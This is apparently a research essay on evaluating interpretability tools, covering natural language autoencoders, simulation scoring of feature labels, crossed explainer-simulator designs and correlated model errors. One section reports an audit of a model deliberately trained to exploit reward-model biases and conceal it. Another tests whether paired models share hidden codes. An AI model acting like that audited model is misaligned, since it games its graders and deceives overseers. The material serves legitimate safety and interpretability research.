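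If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training should gradually favour them. Anthropic expected this but found that the rate of false claims in its Claude autoencoders stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved, though the descriptions also became more useful for answering questions. Rewarding reconstruction seems to make descriptions more informative but not more accurate.

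Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the two parts had begun to communicate through wording that a person would not notice. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and passed the results to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. Summarizing each description in two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

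These tests are good evidence against a code that depends on exact words or their order, but they cannot detect a convention that survives translation. For example, a reconstructor that has learned to interpret a false claim about somebody's name will interpret it equally well in French, because translation preserves the claim.

Replacing the reconstructor is a better test for such conventions. Dingeto did this in an artificial setting where the true content of every activation vector was known. Standard training produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Most of that dependence disappeared when the reconstructor was trained separately, but dependence on true claims remained. Joint training can therefore produce conventions that only the trained pair shares, at least in small artificial models.

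Denamganaï swapped reconstructors between the released Qwen and Gemma autoencoders. Each reconstructor received a description and nine short accounts of a conversation, one true and eight with one or two details changed. Qwen's reconstructor did no better than Gemma's on Qwen's descriptions. Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's on Gemma's descriptions, at least when the true account appeared in its original wording.

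But both pairs did badly, whichever reconstructor read the descriptions. Denamganaï scores each reader on a scale where 0 percent is its score with an unrelated description and 100 percent is a perfect score. When the true account appeared in its original wording, the reconstructors scored about 18 percent for Qwen and at most 28 percent for Gemma. When it was paraphrased, they showed no reliable gain over an unrelated description. A language model acting as judge scored 12 percent with Qwen's descriptions and about 25 percent with Gemma's, compared with 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions left out most of the details that separate a true account from a close rival. When the rivals were accounts of other conversations, the readers of Qwen's descriptions scored 58 to 74 percent.

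*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation vector and still be wrong about it. A feature label has the same defect if it picks out the right texts for the wrong reason.

### Starting from false descriptions

Denamganaï cites a replication on Qwen2.5-7B as evidence that the problem is more than theoretical. The researchers used Anthropic's code and a smaller set of texts to train two autoencoders with different warm starts. For the control, Claude described each text as usual. For the other, they told Claude to write statements related to the text but false. Both autoencoders then went through the same reinforcement learning. Another copy of Claude judged whether the claims in the final descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text.

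| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE at the end | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

After training, the two autoencoders were almost equally good at reconstruction, but one made about a tenth as many plausible claims as the control. Training raised its share of plausible claims slightly, from 0.08 percent, and lowered the control's share from 21 percent.

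The first of the researchers' two explanations is that a few true details account for most of the score. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and an activation vector recorded at that token depends heavily on that word. In support of this, an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which covers the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

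The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about court cases, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood. That would be a shared convention in the full sense, because it would work only for a reader who had learned Claude's habits. Both explanations could be true, but the result for the final paragraph suggests that true details alone could account for most of the score. Testing a reconstructor that had never seen the false descriptions would help settle the matter, because it could use a correctly quoted last word but not the learned pattern.

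In a further experiment, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every description that Claude wrote for the warm start. Reinforcement learning eliminated the sentence within 100 steps. It took up space in a description of limited length and was the same for every text, so it didn't help the reconstruction. False claims that vary with the text can help, so the same pressure doesn't eliminate them.

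The comparison used one small model, and its control also made far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models. It still shows that reconstruction can be nearly as good when almost every claim is false.

### Knowledge that belongs to the describing model

A description can also be true without coming from the activations, because the describing model may use its knowledge of the world to guess what the subject model represents. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026; first published in 2025) tested two earlier methods for this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts an activation vector into a language model, without further training, and has the model complete a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about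 activation vectors. In the main experiments, the describing model was of the same type as the subject model.

The first test used a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama, LIT averaged 64 percent and Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. An ordinary Llama given the original text but no activations also averaged 64 percent. Ministral, a model of similar size, did better with the text alone than with either method. Success on these questions is therefore not evidence that a description contains anything beyond the input and general knowledge.

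The team then trained the subject model on biographies of fictional people, which gave it knowledge that the describing model lacked. In one version, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes matched what their name suggested, and LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3 percent. When the names and attributes were entirely made up, both methods scored zero on every question, although the subject model had learned the answers.

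On the shuffled version, the describing model's answers matched the stereotyped attributes more often than the ones the subject model had learned. The describing model apparently identified the name from the activations and answered from its own associations with such names. A test that used only the unshuffled biographies would have counted many of these answers as successful readings of the subject model.

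The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers taught the made-up facts to the describing model but not to the subject model. A faithful description would contain none of these facts, but the describing model gave the made-up answer 12 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the method and the attribute. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but the guesses would come from a short list that only the describing model had learned.

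The study did not include natural language autoencoders, whose training might teach them to rely more on the activations. It does show that using a copy of the subject model is no safeguard against guessing. A copy has nearly the same general knowledge as the subject model, so its guesses will often be right and hard to tell from readings of the activations.

### Models that explain their own features

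Similarity between the models can also help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first published in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to label SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer received a feature's direction as if it were a token, instead of reading example texts, and learned to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label. The team then tested the explainers on unseen features.

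| Explainer | Agreement with Neuronpedia's label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Neuronpedia's own labels | 100 | 43.3 |

Both measures have a maximum of 100. "Aligned first" means the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activation vectors before training the explainer.

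Llama explained its own features better than Qwen did, and better than a Llama nearly nine times its size without alignment. But the older Llama-3-8B did equally well, and with alignment the larger model did almost as well. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the subject model's. The advantage seems to come from being able to read the direction, and a closely related model has most of that advantage too.

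The simulation scores call for some caution because the team trained both the explainers and the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, using Transluce's method for the simulator. The best explainers scored slightly higher than the Neuronpedia labels themselves. The team attributes this to errors in those labels, which is plausible, since an explainer trained on many labels can average out the mistakes in individual ones. The explainers may also have learned the typical style of label that the simulator handles best.

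Two further tasks avoid the difficulty because the right answers come from experiments on the subject model. In one, the explainer predicted how replacing part of a model's internal activity would change its output. Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself in 64 percent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B was exactly right about Qwen in 54 percent. In the other, the explainer predicted whether and how removing a hint from a question would change the subject model's answer. Qwen was exactly right 83 percent of the time and Llama 58 percent. Neither task used a simulator, so agreement between explainer and simulator cannot explain Qwen's lead.

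This is compatible with the study of made-up biographies. Li, Guo and colleagues trained their explainers on thousands of correct answers about the subject model's internals, whereas LIT was trained on general questions about texts. The right training can teach a copy to use activations it would otherwise neglect in favour of its own guesses.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on a practical task with a known answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that grade answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. One of the biases was a preference for recipes that include chocolate.

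An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model, and had to discover that the odd behaviours came from the model's knowledge of reward-model biases. With the autoencoder, the agent could do this without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help, since they revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The autoencoder did not help the agent find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

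A method that produces many false claims can still lead an auditor to the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating each description as a suggestion, looking for recurring themes, and checking those themes by other means.

It is less clear where the information came from. The team built the verbalizer from the altered Haiku, so the verbalizer had also learned about the fictional paper. The team says that the verbalizer's starting weights had implicit knowledge of the documents, and interprets the result as drawing out what the model knew. This is useful for an audit, which aims to find out what the model knows. But the verbalizer could in principle mention the biases from its own knowledge, even when the activation vector contains only something about chocolate. A control would be to give the same verbalizer activation vectors from an ordinary Haiku that never saw the documents.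 If it still mentioned reward-model biases, the descriptions would reveal what the verbalizer knew without showing that the subject model was representing it at that moment.

### What carries over to simulation scoring

Writing many labels, or revising one repeatedly, and keeping the highest-scoring version will also preserve some of the simulator's quirks. Training a new explainer on the selected labels, as Transluce did, can make those quirks part of its normal style. A score from a simulator that wasn't used to choose the label is therefore more informative than the score used to choose it. It also helps to know how many candidates there were.

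Denamganaï's equation also applies to ordinary scoring, because a simulation score would not change if the explainer rewrote its labels by some rule and the simulator reversed it. But the two models are unlikely to arrive at such a private code without joint training.

False details also affect reconstructors and simulators differently. A reconstructor never sees the text, so a false name can help it work out what the text is about. A simulator reads the test text and uses the label to predict activations on it. If the label wrongly says that a feature responds to only one Korean chronicle, the simulator will predict low values on passages about other chronicles, and the score will fall if the test texts include any.

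The benefit that Li, Guo and colleagues found for similar models mostly disappears in ordinary scoring. Their explainers received a feature's direction, which a copy of the subject model is well suited to read. An ordinary explainer reads excerpts with the active words marked, which any capable model can do. But a model may still supply the answer it expects, as the study of made-up biographies showed. When the same model then acts as simulator, its predictions reflect the same expectation.

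## Does a different simulator reduce the bias?

Using a different model as the simulator, as Oikarinen and Weng require, can remove errors that occur only when the explainer and simulator are the same model or closely related models. A simulator can't use a private code it never learned, and a misreading has no effect if the new simulator interprets the label normally.

A new simulator doesn't remove expectations shared by all models trained on human text. Any competent model reads "dialogue" as conversation between people, so the false label for the quotation-mark feature would score about 0.70 on the 20 example texts with any such simulator. *FADE* (2025), which tests feature labels with four separate measures, describes a less obvious case. A language model may name only the concept when a feature responds to it in English, but add the name of the language when the feature responds to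 it in another language. Suppose a feature responds only to English words for money and the explainer labels it "money". Simulators from several companies would all predict its activations well on English texts, and their scores wouldn't show that the feature is inactive on French ones.

### The crossed design

A single swap doesn't show how much the same-model pairing had added to a score, because the new simulator may be better or worse at following any label. A crossed design separates the two effects. Every explainer labels the same features, and every simulator scores every set of labels on the same texts. With two models, A and B, the average scores might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

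| Labels written by | Simulated by A | Simulated by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Write $S_{AB}$ for the score of A's labels with B as the simulator. The same-model advantage is the average of the same-model pairs minus the average of the crossed pairs:

$$\frac{S_{AA}+S_{BB}}{2}-\frac{S_{AB}+S_{BA}}{2}=0.60-0.54=0.06 .$$

Each average includes each model once as explainer and once as simulator, so differences in general skill cancel when the two averages are compared. If skills and the same-model advantage simply add up, the table also shows that A's labels are 0.03 better than B's and that A is 0.01 better as a simulator. A tester who used only A as the simulator would measure a lead of 0.09 for A's labels, three times the real one.

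Suppose that both models expect features to follow the topic of a text, and that this raises every score on these test texts by 0.10. The four scores become 0.72, 0.65, 0.63 and 0.68. The averages are 0.70 and 0.64, so the advantage is still 0.06. The design can't detect a prior that both models have, because it measures only the expectations that they don't share. If A and B belong to the same family, the family's habits also raise all four scores and cancel out when the averages are subtracted. A larger table with models from several companies would reveal those habits, but a prior that every model learned from human writing would still affect every cell.

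A crossed design also controls for a match between the explainer and the subject model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own behaviour with explanations written by models from other families. Predictors from outside both families did better with the self-explanations, even when the other explainer was the stronger model. If explainer A were related to the subject model, its feature labels might be better for a similar reason. But this gain would appear with both simulators, so it would cancel.

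The subtraction can mislead if skills multiply instead of adding up. The product formula from earlier suggests that they might, since it makes the score the correlation between concept and feature times the correlation between concept and simulator. Suppose the first correlation is 0.9 for A's labels and 0.7 for B's, and the second is 0.8 when A simulates and 0.6 when B does, whoever wrote the label. The four scores are then 0.72, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.42. The subtraction gives an advantage of 0.02, although neither model does better with its own labels. This happens whenever the better explainer is also the better simulator, which is likely. A ratio avoids the problem:

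$$\sqrt{\frac{S_{AA}\,S_{BB}}{S_{AB}\,S_{BA}}} .$$

The ratio equals 1 in this case and about 1.11 for the original table, so same-model pairs score about 11 percent higher in that table. A universal prior that multiplied all four scores by the same factor would also leave the ratio unchanged.

The experiment also needs a fair number of features. If the advantage varies between features with a standard deviation of 0.30, its average has a standard error of 0.03 with 100 features and 0.015 with 400. An average advantage of 0.06 would be hard to establish with 100 features but fairly clear with 400.

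### Comparisons that fill part of the table

Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash to score both its own labels and those of GPT-4o mini, because they wanted to vary the explainer while keeping the scorer fixed. With only one scorer, we cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from better labels or from an advantage when the same model writes and scores them.

*FADE* uses GPT-4o mini to evaluate labels from six explainers for SAE features of Gemma-2-2B. Its clarity measure tests whether texts written to fit a label activate the feature more strongly than other texts. GPT-4o's labels scored highest on clarity, at 0.61, followed by GPT-4o mini's own at 0.58 and Llama-3.3-70B's at 0.54. On the two measures that use ordinary texts, GPT-4o mini's labels tied with Llama's. If GPT-4o mini strongly preferred its own labels, they should have scored highest. It could still have a small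 preference for them, since GPT-4o is both a stronger model and a close relative.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports results for the two crossed cells, where the explainer and scorer are different models. In many language models, a single direction accounts for most of the variation in internal activity, and each SAE training run represents it with a different set of features. Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and tested whether the most important features became easier to label. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the labels and Mistral-Small-24B scored them by detection, and then the two models swapped roles. The score is the probability that the scorer ranks a text that activates the feature above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Results for five of the eight subject models are below, with scores before and after the change in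 training.

| Subject model | Qwen explains, Mistral scores | Mistral explains, Qwen scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 → 0.727 | 0.665 → 0.715 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 → 0.732 | 0.669 → 0.743 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.586 → 0.699 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 → 0.742 | 0.831 → 0.733 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 → 0.760 | 0.789 → 0.751 |

For all eight subject models, the score moved in the same direction with both pairings, so the conclusion about which training method gives better labels did not depend on which model was the explainer and which was the simulator. The size of the effect varied with the pairing. For GPT-2, the gain was 0.257 with Qwen as the explainer and 0.049 with Mistral.

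The pairings also differed on randomly chosen features from the ordinary SAEs, where Qwen's labels scored by Mistral averaged 0.792 over the eight subject models and Mistral's labels scored by Qwen averaged 0.757. Qwen may have written better labels, or Mistral may have been the better scorer, but both roles changed at once, so the results don't show which. Neither model scored its own labels, which is good practice but means the same-model advantage wasn't measured.

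*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two scorers on a larger set of SAEs, trained with the paper's new method and four others. For 128 features of each SAE, a language model wrote a label from 15 texts, and GPT-5-mini predicted which of 15 other texts would activate the feature. GPT-5 then repeated the scoring. For each training method, the two scorers' results correlated at between 0.81 and 0.94. The average scores differed by less than 0.01, and the five methods ranked in the same order.

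The choice between these two scorers evidently matters little for comparing SAEs. But both are OpenAI models, so the result gives no evidence about tendencies they share. In describing the procedure, Jin and colleagues call the scorer independent but don't name the explainer, so we can't tell whether either model scored labels it had written.

High agreement between scorers is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because a shared bias increases agreement too. Suppose that half the variation in each scorer's scores comes from the real quality of the labels, 35 percent from a bias that both scorers share, and 15 percent from errors specific to that scorer. The two sets of scores would then have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, but each would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$ with the real quality.

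Paulo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both explainers and scorers. When the two models scored the same labels, their detection and fuzzing scores had similar distributions, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average. Labels written by Claude did not score much higher than labels written by Llama, and both scored similarly to human labels. Paulo and colleagues discuss the two roles separately, and these averages don't show whether a model gives higher scores to its own labels. But they suggest that changing the model affects simulation more than detection or fuzzing, probably because predicting a value for every token is harder than answering yes or no.

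FADE also provides some evidence on labels optimised for one simulator. It re-examined Transluce's labels for Llama-3.1-8B neurons. The top 10% of sampled labels by simulation score were only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness (whether the concept appears in texts that activate the neuron strongly), and they were worse on purity. FADE's own labels, which were not selected by simulation score, were slightly less clear but much better on responsiveness and purity. FADE used a different scoring model and a different kind of test, so the simulator's quirks are only one possible reason for these results.

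### How alike are separately trained models?

Changing the simulator is most informative when the two models make different mistakes. Researchers have mainly used multiple-choice questions to measure whether models' mistakes differ, since a mistake is easy to identify in that format.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of similarity called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

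$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each chooses at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\times\frac{1}{k-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $k$ is the number of options. For example, two models that give the correct option an average of 0.7 on four-option questions should agree 52 percent of the time by chance. If they agree 76 percent of the time, $\kappa_p$ is $0.24/0.48=0.5$.

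Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. The judges had no answer key, so they relied on their own knowledge. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because similar models are often also accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent correct, compared with 41 percent). Judges also favored similar models from outside their own family, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee neutrality.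 Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure on two public leaderboards. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. Two models therefore don't count as similar merely because both fail on hard questions.

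| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer slightly more often than models from different companies. In a regression on the Helm data, the estimated rate for two models of average accuracy was about 62 percent if they came from the same company and about 60 percent if they came from different ones. Changing companies would therefore remove about 2 of the 29 percentage points by which agreement within a company exceeds chance. On the HuggingFace data, changing both the company and the basic architecture would remove about 14 of 41 points. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

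Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the similarity. CAPA's formula assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options, but almost all models favor some of the same wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that this assumption makes CAPA's values higher than those of a related measure. The format can also produce error patterns unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

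Models also make similar errors on forecasting questions, which have no answer letters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is inevitable, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

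If simulators' errors were this similar, averaging several of them would help little. For $k$ simulators with equally large errors and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the share of one simulator's error variance that remains in the average is

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k} .$$

With three simulators and a correlation of 0.77, about 85 percent remains. With a correlation of 0.2, which is in the human range, about 47 percent would remain.

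Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a pool of frontier models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and on 6 of 200 in a harder one. Both rates are small but much higher than a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations, and using only one model from each provider did not eliminate the difference. On these questions, switching to another model in the pool would not have exposed the mistake.

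### Judging an answer and predicting an activation

These studies don't show how much a shared prior adds to a simulation score, because judges and simulators do different jobs. A judge without an answer key approves answers that match its own beliefs, so it marks errors it shares with the model as correct. As Kim and colleagues found, judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves. They also underrate more accurate models, because they reject right answers to questions they get wrong.

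Simulation scoring compares the simulator's predictions with the subject model's actual activations, so a mistake that the explainer and simulator share lowers the score on any test text that exposes it. By contrast, a judge asked whether "dialogue" sounds like a good label for five excerpts of conversation would say yes.

The similarity that matters for a swap is how alike two simulators' predictions are when they read the same label. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two simulators' scores and $r_{12}$ the correlation between their predictions. Their agreement beyond what the true activations account for is the partial correlation

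$$\frac{r_{12}-r_1r_2}{\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}} .$$

If both simulators score 0.6 and their predictions have a correlation of 0.9, the result is $0.54/0.64\approx 0.84$, so the second simulator gets wrong most of what the first does. This can happen even when neither simulator is at fault, because two simulators that faithfully follow an inaccurate label will make the same wrong predictions. But when their errors overlap this much, replacing one with the other provides little information about the label. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Qwen, Gemma and Phi predicted the outputs of text classifiers, and the kinds of explanation ranked similarly by how much they helped each simulator. This hints that the three use explanations in similar ways.

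### People and simple rules as scorers

Human readers would expose codes and misreadings that only models share. They would still read "dialogue" as conversation, and the English speakers among them may also take English as the default language. But human readers may differ from one another more than models do. A typographer might think of quotation marks where a novelist thinks of conversation. If human readers' errors vary as much as human forecasters' errors do, a few readers with different backgrounds would reveal more than the same number of language models.

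Human checks don't always test for this bias. Jin and colleagues recruited three people to validate GPT-5-mini as a scorer on 30 features. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3 percent of the time on average, and the correlation between human and model scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, depending on the person. But each person made predictions from a description they had written themselves. The study therefore compared people who both described features and made predictions with models that did both, so a label that only models could use would not have caused disagreement.

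A rule-based scorer is a short program that predicts a feature's activation. For the label "the word *hand*", it could predict 1 on "hand" and 0 everywhere else. Anyone can inspect the program, and any expectations in it come from the person who turned the label into a rule. There is no exact test for dialogue, for example, so a programmer might look for text between quotation marks. The false label "dialogue" would then score almost perfectly for a feature that activates on any text between quotation marks, because the programmer's rule unintentionally describes the feature better than the label does. Rules therefore suit labels that name particular words or characters, and work less well for concepts.

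Embedding scoring is a compromise between a rule and a full language model. A small model converts the label and each text into lists of numbers, and the score depends on whether the texts that activate the feature are closer to the label than the others are. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost about $50, less than a tenth as much as detection with Llama. The scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing. The small model also learned from human text which words belong together, so it shares the explainer's expectations about topics, and it is less able than a full language model to apply a precise label.

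### Finding the odd text out

Some tests don't use labels. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed a person or a language model five short texts and asked which one was the intruder. The intruder doesn't activate the feature, while the other four texts activate it at a similar strength. Each text has highlighted words, which are the active words in those four and random words in the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

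Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model, SmolLM2. They were right 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent of the time for texts from the top tenth of a feature's activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Most of the features therefore have a pattern that people can recognise without a label.

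Five language models took the same test. The correlations between their accuracies across the 56 features show how similarly they find features easy or hard:

| | Human | Llama 70B | QwQ 32B | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.77 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.87 |
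| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1 |

The fifth, Llama 8B, was much weaker and had correlations of between 0.58 and 0.65 with the others. The four larger models come from four companies, yet each agrees more with the other three than with the human. Models may share habits that people lack, but noise in the human's results is a simpler explanation. The human did only 10 to 20 trials per feature, while the models did 100. At an accuracy of 65 percent, the standard error is about 12 percentage points with 15 trials and 5 with 100, which lowers the human's correlations. The human also found most features easier than Claude did, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that models are not picking up convoluted patterns that people miss.

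Without a label, there is no code to pass on and no wording to misread, but the tester can still rely on cues in how the researchers built the trial. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapts the test to a model that predicts protein shapes, using stretches of protein in place of texts. The intruder's highlights follow a pattern taken from the feature under test, to make them less revealing. Even so, a rule that picks the stretch with the most unusual number of highlights was right 24 percent of the time. The language model acting as judge was right 34 percent of the time, and about 3 points of that came from this cue. On trials without the cue, one of the study's simple rules beat the judge, reaching 37 percent. Everyday human writing contains little about patterns in proteins, so a language model has fewer useful expectations about them.

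With ordinary text, the tester still has expectations about which texts belong together. Suppose the quotation-mark feature is active in four passages of conversation and the intruder is a recipe. A person or model will correctly pick the recipe, but because it isn't dialogue rather than because it lacks quotation marks. The test would show that the feature has a recognisable pattern, but it can't show which pattern the feature follows or whether a particular label is true. It is more useful alongside a label score. If people and models reliably find the intruder but the label scores badly, the problem is probably the label or the simulator, not the feature.

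## Do held-out contexts reduce the bias?

Changing the simulator leaves the false label "dialogue" at about 0.70, but changing the test texts can lower its score. A held-out context is a test text that the explainer did not see when it wrote the label. Without held-out texts, a label could score well by describing a coincidence in the explainer's examples, such as a character's name that appears in all five. Held-out texts remove that advantage, but they expose a false label like "dialogue", which names a familiar concept, only if they include cases where the concept and the feature's real rule differ.

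### Four kinds of test text

Held-out contexts usually come from the same collection as the explainer's examples. Suppose that in this collection, as in the original 20 texts, dialogue makes up 80 percent of the texts on which the quotation-mark feature fires and 10 percent of those on which it is silent. A new sample with equal numbers of firing and silent texts will again give a score near 0.70. The standard deviation of the score across samples is about 0.16 with 20 texts and 0.016 with 2,000, so a larger sample makes the tester more certain of the same 0.70. Testers can use new samples to detect a label that fitted the first texts by luck, but not one that fits the whole collection for the wrong reason.

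A second option is to sample from a different collection, such as newspapers, which often put quotation marks around titles, single phrases and official statements. If only 3 of 10 firing texts are dialogue, and none of the silent ones are, the score falls to 0.42. The lower score shows the tester that the label works less well on newspapers, but not which label would work better.

Near misses are texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For this feature, the closest in subject would include play scripts and printed interviews. If 7 of the 10 non-activating texts are now dialogue, the score is 0.12. The tester can build this set with a measure of resemblance and doesn't need a rival explanation.

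Contrast contexts distinguish the label from a rival the tester has named, here "text after an opening quotation mark". Five of the firing texts are conversations, and the other five quote song titles or court rulings. Five of the silent texts are conversations without quotation marks, and the other five are neither dialogue nor quotation. The right and wrong predictions then cancel in the formula ($5\times 5-5\times 5=0$), so the score is 0.

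| Test texts | Firing texts that are dialogue | Silent texts that are dialogue | Score of "dialogue" | Score of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sample, same collection | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Newspapers | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Near misses | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Contrast contexts | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 1 |

The contrast set separates the two labels clearly because they make different predictions on 10 of its 20 texts, compared with 3 of the first 20. For the original collection, 0.70 is still the right score for "dialogue", and its score of 0 on the contrast set does not estimate how well it works on ordinary text. The contrast set also can distinguish only between the two labels it was built for. If all its quotation marks are curly, "text after a curly opening mark" will also score 1. And because it tests only whether a label predicts when the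 feature is active, a true label for a feature of a random network would pass too.

### One feature, several collections

Researchers knew before simulation scoring existed that a feature's apparent meaning can depend on the collection of texts used to study it. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron or a combination of neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, may seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. They called this an interpretability illusion and traced it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the texts, because each common collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They recommended testing any hypothesis about a neuron on several collections.

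One response is to take the examples from a mixed collection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, using the Pile, which combines many smaller collections. Each neuron's top-activating texts came from at least two of these, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in one kind of text. The explainer sees only the top-activating texts, so its examples may all be of one kind even when the collection is mixed.

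Van der Ben and colleagues provide a recent example of the illusion, though they present it for another purpose. They had Gemini Flash label the same SAE features from four collections in turn: the Pile, a collection of cleaned web pages called C4, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. One feature of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, received these labels:

| Collection | Label | Simulation score |
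|---|---|---|
| Pile | "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" | 0.68 |
| C4 | "Descriptions of physical properties, processes, or characteristics of objects" | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | "Attribution of statements, observations, or beliefs" | 0.82 |
| GitHub code | Assembly language code, including its comments | 0.82 |

Van der Ben and colleagues cite this feature as one whose score is stable across collections. But the four labels have almost nothing in common, so at most one can be a good general description. Each label was scored on the collection it was written from. A tester with only one collection would have seen a respectable score and had no evidence of the problem.

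The natural next step, which Van der Ben and colleagues did not take, is to score all four labels on all four collections. If the code label scored 0.82 on code and near zero elsewhere, it would describe only what the feature does in code. If all four labels scored well everywhere, the simulator would probably be relying on something other than the labels.

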